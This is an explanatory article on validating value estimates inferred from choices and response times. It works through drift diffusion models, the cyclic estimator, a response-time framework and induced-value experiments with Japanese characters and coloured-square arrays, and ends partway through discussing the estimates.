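# Validating value estimates inferred from behaviour when no ground truth is available

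## What is inferred from behaviour, and what is there to check it against?

Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists often need to know how much something is worth to a particular person, and one way to estimate this is to observe the person's choices. For example, a student in a laboratory chooses between pairs of snacks for an hour or so. A statistical procedure then computes a value for each snack from her choices, and sometimes also from how long each choice took. Researchers use such values to predict what people will choose next, to judge whether a policy serves them well and, more recently, to train AI systems on human preferences. But nobody has a list of the correct values to check these estimates against. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that its own procedure could not be tested against any firm standard where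 worth is a matter of personal taste.

The *subjective value* of an option, which economists also call its utility, is a number that represents how much the option is worth to a particular chooser and guides their choice. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe it as a hypothesised quantity on a common scale that makes food, water and free time comparable. A *value estimator* is a procedure that computes subjective values from observed choices, sometimes with response times. A *reported value* is one that the person states, as a rating or an amount they would pay or accept. *Ground truth* is an independently known value that a researcher can score an estimate against.

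Values inferred from people's choices can differ noticeably from the values they report. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) re-examined an experiment in which 30 people first stated how much they would pay, from nothing to three dollars, for each of 60 snacks. Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, with every snack appearing seven times. They chose the snack with the higher stated price in only 64 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

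### Why inconsistent choices carry information

An estimator that works from choices depends on those choices being somewhat inconsistent. Suppose the student takes chocolate over pretzels every time. Her choices then show which snack she prefers but almost nothing about how much she prefers it, since she might like chocolate slightly more or enormously more. If she takes chocolate three times in four, that share is a clue to the strength of her preference. Reading it this way assumes that the more strongly a person prefers one option to another, the more likely she is to choose it. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) place this premise at the centre of their theory in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*. It has a long history in the study of perception, where people pick out the brighter of two lights more reliably when the difference in brightness is larger. Alós-Ferrer,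 Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, count this regularity among the most robust in psychology.

A very common rule for turning choice shares into distances, the logit, equates the difference in value between two options with the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If the student takes chocolate over pretzels three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is about 1.1. If she also takes pretzels over raisins three times in four, chocolate should stand 2.2 above raisins. The rule then predicts that she would take chocolate over raisins nine times in ten, a comparison she may never have faced. But if she takes one option every time, the odds are infinite and the rule gives no finite difference. Near that extreme, a single choice can change the estimate substantially. Moving from 98 to 99 choices in 100 adds about 0.7 to the estimated difference,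 whereas moving from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. Berlinghieri and colleagues note that their own estimator also needs at least some pairs with choice probabilities other than 0 or 1. In practice, the experimenter must show some pairs repeatedly or pool data from people who faced overlapping pairs.

Values inferred this way have no natural zero. Raisins at 0, pretzels at 1.1 and chocolate at 2.2 imply the same choices as 10, 11.1 and 12.2, because the choice rule uses only the differences between values. The values also have no natural unit, since doubling both the values and the assumed noise in the student's choices leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in both their zero and their unit. Berlinghieri and colleagues therefore fix the amount of noise by convention and, when they plot their estimates, set the lowest value in each set of options to zero.

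An estimate of 2.2 for chocolate cannot be compared directly with a stated price of $2.20. A researcher can instead test whether estimates and prices fall on a straight line, so that equal differences in one correspond to equal differences in the other. A curve is a sign that something is wrong somewhere.

The rule that links value to choice is itself an assumption, and choices alone cannot vindicate it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without some assumption about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, and that with a suitable assumption one can "learn" anything. Imagine that the student's appetite swings. On six occasions in ten chocolate is worth one unit more to her than raisins, and on the other four it is worth two units less. She picks chocolate most of the time, although on average raisins are worth 0.2 units more to her. A researcher who assumes symmetrical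 noise will get the order backwards. (Response times can help here, since large differences tend to produce fast choices, and her choices of raisins would be suspiciously quick.)

Cavagnaro and Regenwetter give a related case with three gambles: a 10 per cent chance of $100, a 50 per cent chance of $40, and a sure $25. They describe one chooser who seeks risk and another who avoids it, but the strengths of their preferences across the three pairs of gambles fall in the same order. A researcher who assumes only that stronger preferences produce more frequent choices cannot tell these two people apart. A researcher who adds a specific formula for the link may obtain a narrow confidence interval for someone's attitude to risk, but the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

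### Tasks with a known answer, and tasks without one

Experimenters can avoid part of this difficulty by using an *objective-value task*, in which they set what each option pays. Berlinghieri and colleagues used two existing datasets from such tasks. In one, people chose between Japanese characters, each of which paid a constant reward with its own probability, from 0.2 to 0.8. In the other, they chose between grids of coloured squares, and each colour was worth a set sum. Participants had learned the payoffs in a training phase, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the known payoffs.

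In a *subjective-value task*, an option's worth depends on the chooser's own preferences, as it does with snacks. Researchers usually ask participants to report how much they value each item before asking them to choose. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* brings together six food-choice studies that used this order. In four of them, participants rated how much they would like to eat each item. In the other two, they stated the most they would pay for it, in an auction whose rules reward an honest answer. Participants in all six studies then chose between pairs of items.

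The contrast is slightly less clear than it sounds, because in an objective-value task the experimenter knows the payoff but not exactly what it is worth to the participant. A grid that pays twice as much is worth twice as much only to someone who values money in proportion. Berlinghieri and colleagues assume this when they score the accuracy of estimates for individual participants, yet they interpret a slight upward bend in the estimated value of money as a fact about the participants. Both choices are defensible. Proportional value is a mild assumption for small sums that convert to cash at a fixed rate, and no assumption nearly as strong can be made about how much a student likes raisins.

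### The argument for leaving the snacks out

An estimator would be most useful in subjective-value tasks. Berlinghieri and colleagues build theirs on the drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, which determines both the choice and its timing. The average speed of accumulation depends on the difference in value between the two options, so the values can be inferred from choices and response times. Researchers might then be able to skip long rating sessions. Berlinghieri and colleagues also object to these sessions because, on one interpretation of the model, people know their own preferences only imperfectly and discover them while deliberating, so people asked for ratings beforehand would be reporting preferences they do not yet fully know.

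Even so, the researchers tested the estimator only on objective-value tasks, where they could compare its estimates with known payoffs. "In subjective-value tasks, there is no ground truth", and the estimates can be compared only with what people report. If the estimates and reports turned out to lie on a curve, the fault might be in the estimator or in the reports, and the researchers could not tell which. They concluded that subjective-value tasks were not appropriate for validating the estimator in that article, and called validation on those tasks "a next step".

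Suppose an estimator infers from a student's choices that raisins, pretzels and chocolate are worth 1, 4 and 9 to her, but she rates them 1, 2 and 3. The snacks may really be worth 1, 4 and 9 to her, with her ratings compressing the differences between higher values. Or they may be worth 1, 2 and 3, with the estimator exaggerating those differences. Both explanations fit all six numbers. Adding snacks or participants would show more precisely how the estimates relate to the ratings, but not which of the two is distorted. Her tastes may also have changed between rating and choosing, in which case each set of numbers may have been right when it was collected.

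A straight-line relationship between estimates and reports would have been reassuring, but it wouldn't have shown that the estimates were right, because both can be distorted in the same way. If bright packaging raises both the student's ratings of a snack and her readiness to choose it, her ratings will agree with the estimates inferred from her choices, and both will overstate what she gets from eating it.

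Berlinghieri and colleagues nonetheless recommend their estimator for subjective-value tasks. They note that the theory covers any choice process driven by differences in value, and that models of this family already describe subjective choices well. The second reason is weaker than it appears. The initial model that Zylberberg and colleagues fit to the snack data takes the stated prices as input and derives the speed of accumulation from them, so a good fit depends on the same reports whose validity is in doubt. Such a fit supports the general form of the model but doesn't show whether values recovered without any reports would be correct.

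### Two meanings of "no ground truth"

So far we have treated the student's liking for chocolate as a definite quantity that nobody else can see. "No ground truth" can mean this, but it can also mean that no definite quantity exists.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, borrows an illustration from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compared views of value to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. In his view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, perhaps with bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which means people know their values as they know the multiplication table. If he were right, their reports would be true and there would be no validation problem. The third says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", meaning that people construct a preference as they answer.

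Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when asked for them. His main evidence is that people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected, even though the two questions are formally equivalent ways of asking which they prefer. He quotes the advice that surveys of the environment's worth should help the public build values rather than try to uncover existing ones. But he makes the claim for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it would need further support to cover a bar of chocolate.

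Hayden and Niv argue that people may choose without consulting any internal value, even between an apple and an orange. A person can instead follow a rule of thumb, comparing the options on one feature and moving to the next only if the first does not decide it. Someone who works by such rules might consistently choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a pattern that no fixed assignment of values fits. Hayden and Niv warn that letting values vary with whatever the person has just seen or chosen becomes circular, because values adjusted to fit every choice cannot explain those choices. They still allow that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and that experimenters can estimate them roughly.

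A third position, between a fixed hidden value and no value at all, is that the student forms a value while deciding and that it lasts for a while. Zylberberg and colleagues favour something like this for their snack data over the usual explanation that people retrieve a stable value with some noise. Chocolate would then have a true value to her on the fortieth trial, but an estimator that averages over the whole session would return the mean of a changing quantity. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that if people create values at the moment of choice, the limits of stated prices as predictors also apply to choices and to any other measure of preference.

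How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. Economists have long treated people as if they maximised utility, much as Milton Friedman's expert billiards player shoots as if he knew geometry. That is enough for forecasting. If the student's future choices match the forecast, it makes little difference whether a stored value lay behind them, and the forecaster can always check against more choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) lists prediction of this kind among the standard uses of choice data, but it also reports a growing acceptance among economists that preferences could be meaningful beyond their interpretation as choices. Judgements of welfare need preferences to have some such further meaning. Saying that a policy leaves people better off because it gives them more of what they value assumes that the estimate measures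 something they care about, and a successful forecast does not establish that.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they teach a system what people want. They commonly ask many people to compare pairs of options, then infer from the answers a latent reward, a hidden score meant to account for the choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to recover how strong each preference is, and argues that knowing the strength of preferences as well as their order helps a system generalise. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) starts from the drift diffusion model, lets each person have their own values, and aims to estimate the average across the population. That average is meant to represent what the group as a whole wants, and the only evidence for it is people's choices and response times.

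## How does an estimator turn choices and response times into values?

The simplest estimator, logistic regression, ignores response times. It applies the logit rule, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values, to all of a person's choices at once. The researcher makes a table with one row for each trial and one column for each option. If the student sees chocolate on the left and pretzels on the right, the chocolate column holds 1, the pretzel column holds −1 and the other option columns hold 0. A final column records whether she chose the option on the left. The regression finds the coefficients, one per option, that make her choices most probable. These are her estimated values, once the researcher has set one of them to zero.

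Berlinghieri and colleagues ran a regression of this kind to compare with their own method. They could code each choice as correct or incorrect because they knew the payoffs. A choice between snacks has no correct answer, but coding choices as left or right gives the same coefficients as long as the regression has no constant term.

Logistic regression cannot distinguish a strong preference from careful choosing. A student who takes chocolate over pretzels nine times out of ten may like chocolate much more, or she may like it only slightly more and think hard before choosing. Response times can distinguish these cases, but only with a model of the decision process.

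### The drift diffusion model

An online tutorial, *The Basic Drift Diffusion Model*, explains the idea with the example of someone deciding whether to eat a handful of chocolate truffles. At each instant the brain computes a reading of the evidence for saying yes, and noise can push a single reading up or down by about 5. A first reading of +2 therefore means little, but if the next two are +4 and +1, the total of +7 is slightly outside the range of the noise. Someone who wanted to be fairly sure might keep adding readings until the total reached +30 or −30, while someone in a hurry might stop at +10 or −10 and make more mistakes. Under this rule, close decisions take longer than clear ones.

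In a choice between two snacks, A and B, the running total is the net evidence for A over B. Its average rate of change is the *drift*, μ. The *threshold*, λ, is the distance from zero at which the person decides, taking A if the total reaches λ and B if it reaches −λ. The *noise* is the random variation around the drift. By convention, Berlinghieri and colleagues fix the noise at √2, which gives these formulas:

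log-odds of choosing A over B = λμ

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−λμ))

mean decision time = (λ/μ) × tanh(λμ/2)

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1 for large positive numbers. The choice margin, which is the share of A choices minus the share of B choices, equals tanh(λμ/2). As the drift approaches zero, A and B become equally likely to be chosen and the mean time rises toward its maximum, λ²/2.

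Suppose one student has a drift of 1 and a threshold of 2. She chooses A 88 per cent of the time and takes 1.5 seconds on average. Another student has half the drift and twice the threshold. He also chooses A 88 per cent of the time, but he takes 6.1 seconds on average. Logistic regression would estimate the same difference in value for both. The drift diffusion model would estimate half as large a difference for him, because his caution also makes his choices consistent.

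### Why the drift must be a difference of values

So far, the drifts for different pairs don't have to be consistent with each other. They could favour A over B, B over C and C over A, like the choices that Hayden and Niv describe, and the model would still fit each pair well. To get values, the researcher has to assume that the drift for each pair is the value of one option minus the value of the other.

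Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2019), in *A behavioral characterization of the Drift Diffusion Model*, give a possible physical basis for this assumption. They suppose that each option drives its own population of neurons, which fires at an average rate equal to the option's value, with independent noise. The net evidence is one population's accumulated activity minus the other's, so the drift is the difference between the values. The difference between two independent noises of equal size is √2 times as large as either one, which is where the convention comes from.

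If every drift is a difference of values, the drift for A over C must equal the drift for A over B plus the drift for B over C. Berlinghieri and colleagues call this the *triangle equality*. The condition is demanding because, with six options and one value fixed at zero, the other five values must reproduce the drifts for all fifteen pairs. The log-odds must add up in the same way, since they are the drifts multiplied by a single threshold.

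Baldassi and colleagues show that the condition can also be stated using only choice probabilities. Someone may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, or may make the three opposite choices. The triangle equality holds exactly when these two cycles are equally probable. The model therefore allows inconsistent choices, provided that they are no more likely to run in one direction than the other.

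### The cyclic estimator, step by step

Even when the triangle equality is true of a person, her observed choices will usually violate it, because a finite number of trials gives only approximate choice shares. Berlinghieri and colleagues designed the *cyclic estimator* to restore it. ("Cyclic" is their term for quantities that satisfy the equality, which is confusing, since economists normally call preferences cyclic when they go round in circles.)

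Suppose a student chooses A over B in 70 per cent of trials, B over C in 70 per cent and A over C in 80 per cent. Her mean decision times for these pairs are 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 seconds.

The calculation starts from the log-odds of the observed choice shares, which are 0.847 for 70 per cent and 1.386 for 80 per cent. Adding the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C puts A 1.694 above C, but the direct comparison puts it 1.386 above, so no three values can reproduce all three log-odds. The gap between A and B is 0.847 if we compare them directly and 0.539 if we measure both against C.

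Such disagreements can even reverse a ranking. Berlinghieri and colleagues describe three options with true values of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1. The best option beats the middle one 56 per cent of the time and the worst 62 per cent of the time, while the middle one beats the worst 56 per cent of the time. These probabilities are so close that, in a modest sample, the middle option could easily beat the worst more often than the best option does. The best option would then rank above the middle one in a direct comparison but below it when both were compared with the worst.

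The cyclic estimator removes the conflict by averaging over intermediate options. For each pair, it uses every option in the set in turn as the intermediate and adds the log-odds for the two steps. For A over B, going through C gives 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539. A and B also count as intermediates, and each gives the direct figure of 0.847 because an option's log-odds against itself are zero. The average of 0.847, 0.847 and 0.539 is 0.745. The same calculation gives 0.745 for B over C and 1.489 for A over C, which equals the sum of the other two apart from rounding.

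The fitted log-odds satisfy the triangle equality with the smallest possible sum of squared changes from the observed ones. In this example, each value changes by 0.103. The direct comparison has two-thirds of the weight with three options but only one-third with six, where the four indirect routes share the rest.

The threshold comes next. Rearranging the formula for mean time gives

λ² = mean time × log-odds / tanh(log-odds/2)

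so each pair supplies its own estimate of λ². The adjusted log-odds and mean times give 3.97, 3.97 and 4.01. Their average is 3.98, and its square root gives a threshold of about 2.00.

| Pair | Observed share | Observed log-odds | Adjusted log-odds | Share after adjustment | Mean time | λ² from this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.745 | 68% | 1.9 s | 3.97 |
| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.745 | 68% | 1.9 s | 3.97 |
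| A over C | 80% | 1.386 | 1.489 | 82% | 1.7 s | 4.01 |

Dividing the adjusted log-odds by the threshold gives the differences in value. With C at 0, B is worth 0.37 and A is worth 0.75.

If the student saw each pair equally often, logistic regression would give log-odds of 0.756, 0.756 and 1.513, nearly the same as the averaging formula. But logistic regression gives more influence to a pair that appeared in fifty trials than to one that appeared in five, while the averaging formula weights their log-odds equally.

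The estimator can also fill in missing comparisons. Suppose the student has compared A with B, B with C, and C with D, but no other pairs. Adding neighbouring log-odds gives the log-odds for A against C and for B against D. A second pass estimates A against D by averaging the routes through B and C, and a final pass restores the triangle equality throughout. This works whenever a chain of comparisons connects all the options. If she had compared sweet snacks only with sweet snacks and salty only with salty, the estimator would produce two separate scales and could not place one relative to the other. Estimates from long chains are also less reliable than those from short ones, because each link adds sampling error.

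Berlinghieri and colleagues prove that the cyclic estimator's estimates converge on the true drifts and threshold as the number of trials grows, and that its estimated drifts satisfy the triangle equality at every sample size. Raw log-odds used as drifts, with a known threshold, also converge on the true drifts, but they do not satisfy the triangle equality at every sample size. Both proofs assume that the data came from a drift diffusion model whose drifts equal differences in value.

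### What the response times contribute

In this procedure, the choices alone fix the relative spacing of the values. The mean response times determine only the threshold, which then divides every difference. If the student in the example had taken four times as long over every decision, her threshold would double to 4.00 and the values of B and A would halve to 0.19 and 0.37, but B would still lie halfway between C and A.

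A researcher who wants to know whether one student cares more about snacks than another needs to separate strength of preference from caution, and response times make that possible. But response times don't help someone check whether one student's estimated values fall on a straight line against her ratings, because rescaling the estimates doesn't change whether they do. Berlinghieri and colleagues in effect confirmed this in a simulation. Shuffling the response times across trials didn't change the accuracy of the cyclic estimates, because the researchers stretched every set of estimates to a common range before scoring it.

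Comparing a person's estimates with her ratings would therefore test the logit rule and the averaging step, but hardly test the part of the theory about time.

### Hierarchical fitting

The usual way to fit a drift diffusion model makes fuller use of the response times. Berlinghieri and colleagues compared their estimator with HDDM, a software package that fits the model by Bayesian hierarchical estimation. This method treats each person's parameters as draws from a distribution that describes the whole group. It starts with broad assumptions about that distribution, then uses long computer simulations to find which parameters are plausible given everyone's choices and response times. Berlinghieri and colleagues used HDDM to estimate a threshold, a value for each option and a *non-decision time*, the part of the response time spent seeing the options and moving a hand. They ran four simulations,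 each with 4,000 warm-up steps and 6,000 further steps.

HDDM uses each individual response time and pools information across participants, so the estimates for someone with few trials also draw on the other participants' data. The cyclic estimator can work with one participant and needs only the choice share and mean response time for each pair. In a simulation of 100 participants, HDDM took 577 minutes and the cyclic estimator took 190 microseconds, but HDDM was more accurate.

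Pooling is especially risky when value depends on taste. If most participants love chocolate and one dislikes it, a hierarchical fit will tend to pull her estimate towards theirs, most strongly when she has made few choices. In many laboratory tasks, people are similar enough that this improves estimates on average, but it would be a drawback in a method meant to find out how an unusual person differs from the rest.

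### What the estimator takes for granted

The cyclic estimator assumes that the evidence starts midway between the two thresholds, meaning that the person does not favour either response beforehand. Many people do favour one, such as the option on the left. Berlinghieri and colleagues leave this case to future research because there are then no simple formulas for recovering the parameters from choice shares and response times.

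The basic version also treats the whole response time as decision time. Berlinghieri and colleagues put the non-decision time at about 0.26 and 0.23 seconds in their two datasets. If 0.3 seconds of each response in the worked example had nothing to do with deciding, subtracting it would lower the threshold from 2.00 to 1.83 and raise the values of B and A to 0.41 and 0.82. The relative spacing stays the same, so ignoring non-decision time matters mainly for comparisons between people or between tasks.

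Berlinghieri and colleagues also propose extending the estimator to infer the non-decision time from the data. A fixed delay lengthens every response equally, so it does not change the variance of the response times. The estimator can therefore infer the threshold from the variance, and the non-decision time is the part of the mean response time that the threshold and drift do not explain. They describe this version as untested.

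Unanimous choices are a more serious difficulty because their log-odds are infinite. Berlinghieri and colleagues replace the zero share with a very small positive number, but the result can depend heavily on which number they pick. If A beats C in every trial of the example, while the other two shares stay at 70 per cent, the adjusted log-odds of A over B are 1.81 when we replace the zero with 0.01 and 2.58 when we replace it with 0.001. The data give no basis for choosing between these figures, and the averaging step means that the arbitrary replacement also affects estimates for pairs on which the student did vary her choices. Snack experiments are prone to this problem, since most people have a few items that they would never pick.

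The model also assumes that the values, the threshold and the noise stay the same from trial to trial. If so, a person choosing between a given pair should take the same time on average whether she picks the more or the less valuable option. In real data, choices of the less valuable option are often slower or faster, and researchers commonly let the drift and starting point vary between trials to account for this. Berlinghieri and colleagues warn that their estimator may perform worse on such data.

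For example, when a student's appetite swings between chocolate and raisins, the cyclic estimator averages all her response times for the pair, so it loses the information in her quick choices of raisins. The estimator also assumes that the model suits the dataset, and separate tests on the choices and times are needed to check this.

### A more general framework

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, by Federico Echenique, Alireza Fallah and Michael Jordan, uses the times directly and makes fewer assumptions about the decision process. It starts from the fact that, in the drift diffusion model, the choice margin divided by the mean decision time equals the drift divided by the threshold. If the student takes A over B 70 per cent of the time, the margin is 0.4, and dividing it by the mean decision time of 1.9 seconds gives 0.21.

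On average, the evidence at the end of a decision equals its starting point plus the drift multiplied by the time taken. The final evidence is always plus or minus the threshold, so its average is the threshold multiplied by the choice margin. If the evidence starts at zero, the ratio of drift to threshold therefore equals the choice margin divided by the average time. The same holds if the starting point varies randomly around zero, because the variation averages out. The framework therefore works with a random starting point even when its distribution is unknown, whereas the standard method of maximum likelihood becomes intractable.

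A constant bias towards the left-hand option would still distort the ratio if the researcher recorded choices as left or right. Randomising the side each snack appears on, and recording which snack the student chose, should turn that bias into variation around zero.

To estimate values from the ratio, Echenique and colleagues define a penalty for each trial:

penalty = t × g²/2 − z × g

Here t is the response time, z is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if she chose the second, and g is the ratio that a candidate set of values predicts. Over many trials with one pair, the average penalty is smallest when g equals the mean of z divided by the mean of t. The estimator chooses the values that minimise the average penalty across all pairs. In the worked example, measured in units of the threshold, this puts A 0.189 above B and B 0.189 above C, while the cyclic estimates give gaps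 of 0.187. The two methods agree closely because the invented data are almost consistent with the model.

The log-odds and the ratio can diverge when choices are nearly unanimous. If the student always takes A over C in 1.2 seconds, the log-odds are infinite but the ratio is 1 divided by 1.2, or 0.83.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same ratio to train models on human preferences. They prove that the error of a logistic estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true values, while the error of their own estimate grows only polynomially. For example, with a threshold and noise of 1, a person would choose the lesser option about once in 400 trials if the difference in value were 3, and about once in 3,000 if it were 4. Distinguishing these two cases from choices alone would take very many trials, but the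 mean decision time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25.

Their result depends on clean measurements of decision time. When decisions are this quick, the time needed to see the options and press a key can make up a large part of the response. Sawarni and colleagues treat this non-decision time as known in their main analysis. They design their method so that a small mistake about it has only a second-order effect, which means that halving the mistake cuts the resulting error to roughly a quarter. They also assume that everyone in the data shares the same values, apart from differences that the recorded features capture.

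Echenique and colleagues usually describe options by their attributes instead of giving each option its own free value. A payment, for example, has an amount and a delay, and the estimator infers how much weight a person puts on each. It can then use those weights to value payments the person never saw. A researcher studying snacks could use attributes such as sugar and salt, but these might leave out whatever makes the student like raisins. The researcher could also treat each snack as its own attribute, which again gives one coefficient per option.

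For this setting they prove that the expected squared error in the estimated drift falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of trials. Doubling the number of trials halves the guaranteed limit on the squared error, and halving the typical error takes about four times as many. The guarantee requires several conditions:

- The person decides by a drift diffusion process with a constant threshold.
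- The drift is a weighted sum of differences in known attributes, with the same weights throughout.
- The attributes lie within a bounded range.
- The pairs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The limit on the error also grows with the number of attributes, so sixty snacks with sixty separate coefficients need far more trials than payments with two attributes. The guarantee covers the drift averaged over pairs like those in the experiment, not each weight. If larger payments always came with longer delays, the estimator could predict the drift well and still get the weights on amount and delay wrong.

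When the drift depends on the attributes in a more complicated way, the guarantee weakens. For one broad class of such models, the excess penalty on new data shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n. In either case, combining choices and times through the ratio gives only the weights divided by the threshold. Without the times, the method reduces to logistic regression, which gives the weights multiplied by the threshold. A researcher with both estimates can separate the weights from the threshold. In the worked example, dividing the log-odds of 0.745 by the ratio of 0.187 gives 3.98, which is the square of the threshold.

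Echenique and colleagues applied the framework to data from an existing experiment in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum immediately and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model with response times got 6.3 per cent of these predictions wrong, compared with 7.5 per cent for the model with choices alone. A competing model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately towards a threshold, got 12.2 per cent wrong.

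Using response times improves prediction by about half a choice per person. But for almost 90 per cent of participants, it also raised the estimated discount factor, making them appear more patient. Echenique and colleagues regard these estimates as more credible because they come from the model that predicts better. Their argument is reasonable but weak, because such a small improvement in prediction could accompany quite different estimates of patience, and nobody knew how patient the participants really were.

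They also report that about 95 per cent of observed response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. This is as much a warning sign as a success, because only about four-fifths of decision times in a drift diffusion process should fall that close to the mean. The fitted models therefore appear to predict more variable times than people produced.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reuses the same experiment to estimate average preferences from anonymous choices, using 13,793 observations from 98 of the participants. It concludes that response times contain information about preferences that choices lack, even where the drift diffusion model is only an approximation. The paper scores its estimates against a target made by fitting a logistic model to each person's choices and averaging the results. The test therefore shows how close an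 estimator that uses response times can come to the result of logistic regression on the full data. If people's choices misrepresent how they value money and delay, the target contains the same error.

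## Does the estimator recover values that the experimenter has set?

The most direct way to test an estimator is to run it on choices between options whose worth the experimenter already knows. Nobody knows what chocolate is worth to the student, but the experimenter can give her a plastic token and promise to buy it back for a dollar. The token is worth something to her only because of that promise, and economists call its worth an *induced value*.

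### What a promise of money fixes

Vernon Smith (1976) set out the theory of induced value in *Experimental economics*. He wanted to test market theories in the laboratory, so he needed to control how much traders valued the goods.

Smith's central postulate in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) is *non-satiation*. If a choice is costless and the two alternatives differ only in how much money they yield, a person who decides for herself will always take the larger sum. The utility of money, U(M), therefore rises whenever M rises. Smith adds that setting values through payments is less artificial than it looks, since shares, bonds and banknotes also get their value from the claims they give their holders.

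For a market experiment, this postulate is enough. Suppose a buyer can redeem her first token for $5, her second for $4 and her third for $3, and the market price is $3.50. She gains $1.50 on the first token and $0.50 on the second, but she would lose $0.50 on the third, so she buys two. In general, she picks the quantity q that maximises U[R(q) − pq], where R(q) is the total she can redeem and p is the price. At the maximum,

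(R′(q) − p) × U′ = 0

Non-satiation makes U′ positive, so the equation reduces to R′(q) = p. The experimenter can work out the subject's demand without knowing anything else about how the subject values money.

Testing an estimator requires more than non-satiation, which fixes only the order of values, because an estimator also gives the distances between them. Take three options that pay 10, 20 and 30 points. If value is proportional to points, the middle option lies halfway between the other two. If value follows the square root of the points, it lies 57 per cent of the way up, and if value follows the square, it lies 38 per cent of the way up. All three patterns satisfy non-satiation. A curve in a plot of estimates against payoffs may therefore mean that the estimator is faulty or that the person's values are not proportional to points.

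A researcher who counts the curve as an error must assume that value is proportional to money, which many economists and psychologists would not expect. In *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, Blair Shevlin, Stephanie Smith and colleagues (2022) describe a widespread belief that the step from $11 to $12 feels smaller than the step from $1 to $2.

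An experimenter can avoid assumptions about money by keeping the prize fixed and varying the chance of winning it. According to expected utility theory, an option that wins with probability p is worth

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(lose)

This is linear in p, whatever the shape of U. But the theory assumes that people weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and they often don't. Berlinghieri and colleagues note that people usually give too much weight to small probabilities when an experimenter states them, and too little when they learn the probabilities from experience.

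Non-satiation also creates a problem for the estimator, which needs inconsistent choices. If each option were labelled with its payoff, participants would take the larger sum almost every time. The experiments behind both datasets therefore represented the payoffs with symbols or colours, so participants had to remember or add up what each option was worth. The estimator uses their mistakes to infer how far apart the values are.

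### Two experiments with learned payoffs

The first dataset comes from a 2014 experiment by Cavanagh, Wiecki and colleagues with 20 participants from Brown University. Each participant learned six Japanese characters, which won with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In training, each character appeared with only one partner: 0.8 with 0.2, 0.7 with 0.3, and 0.6 with 0.4. Training ran in blocks of 60 trials until the participant chose the better character in at least 65, 60 and 50 per cent of trials with these pairs, respectively. Anyone who had not met all three targets after six blocks went on to the test anyway.

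In the test, participants chose between the two characters in each of the fifteen possible pairs, eight times per pair, without feedback. They then repeated the whole task with six new characters, so each participant made 240 test choices in total.

The 50 per cent target for the closest pair is what someone would achieve by guessing, so a participant could pass without having learned which character won 60 per cent of the time and which won 40 per cent. The payoffs are therefore ground truth about the characters, but only an approximate guide to what participants believed.

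Participants received $20 or course credit. Berlinghieri and colleagues describe this payment as independent of the participants' choices, so winning brought satisfaction but no extra money. Smith accepts such "game value" as long as people prefer a larger imaginary profit to a smaller one, but he warns that results obtained this way are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task.

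In the second dataset, money did depend on the choices. Shevlin and colleagues recruited 81 people at Ohio State University. They excluded seven who reported colour blindness and four whose choices were not significantly better than chance, which left 70. Participants saw a spectrum of twelve colours worth from 1 to 12 points and learned whether the values rose or fell from left to right. They then practised choosing between arrays of six coloured squares, each worth the sum of its squares, and saw both totals after each choice. They practised in blocks of 30 trials until they chose correctly in 70 per cent of a block or had completed six blocks.

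The test consisted of 270 choices without feedback. The experimenters built pairs of arrays of medium value, then made low and high versions by subtracting or adding 4 points on every square. The tiers were therefore 24 points apart but otherwise matched. In half of the blocks, participants knew which tier was coming. Berlinghieri and colleagues used the other half, in which the tiers were mixed, so they had 135 choices per person, or 45 in each tier. Shevlin and colleagues had removed about 3 per cent of trials because the response times were unusually long or short.

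Participants earned a dollar for every thirty points, and the arrays in a pair differed by one to five points, so a correct choice earned 3 to 17 cents more than an incorrect one. Smith cautions that an experimenter controls the reward but cannot observe how burdensome the participant finds the thinking, and he recommends making rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task. Three cents may be too little to justify adding up six colours, so some mistakes on close pairs may reflect a reasonable decision not to bother. The estimator would treat those mistakes as evidence that the arrays were close in value.

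### What the estimates looked like

Berlinghieri and colleagues first pooled the choices in each dataset as though one person had made them all. In the Cavanagh data, the estimated values were nearly linear in the probability of winning. In the Shevlin data, they were nearly linear within each tier, but the slope increased slightly from the low tier to the high one (P = 0.003). Across the three tiers, the relationship therefore appears mildly convex, with an extra point worth more when the arrays are already valuable. Berlinghieri and colleagues call the linear relationship perhaps their most notable empirical finding, and conclude that participants had learned the payoffs and were maximising them.

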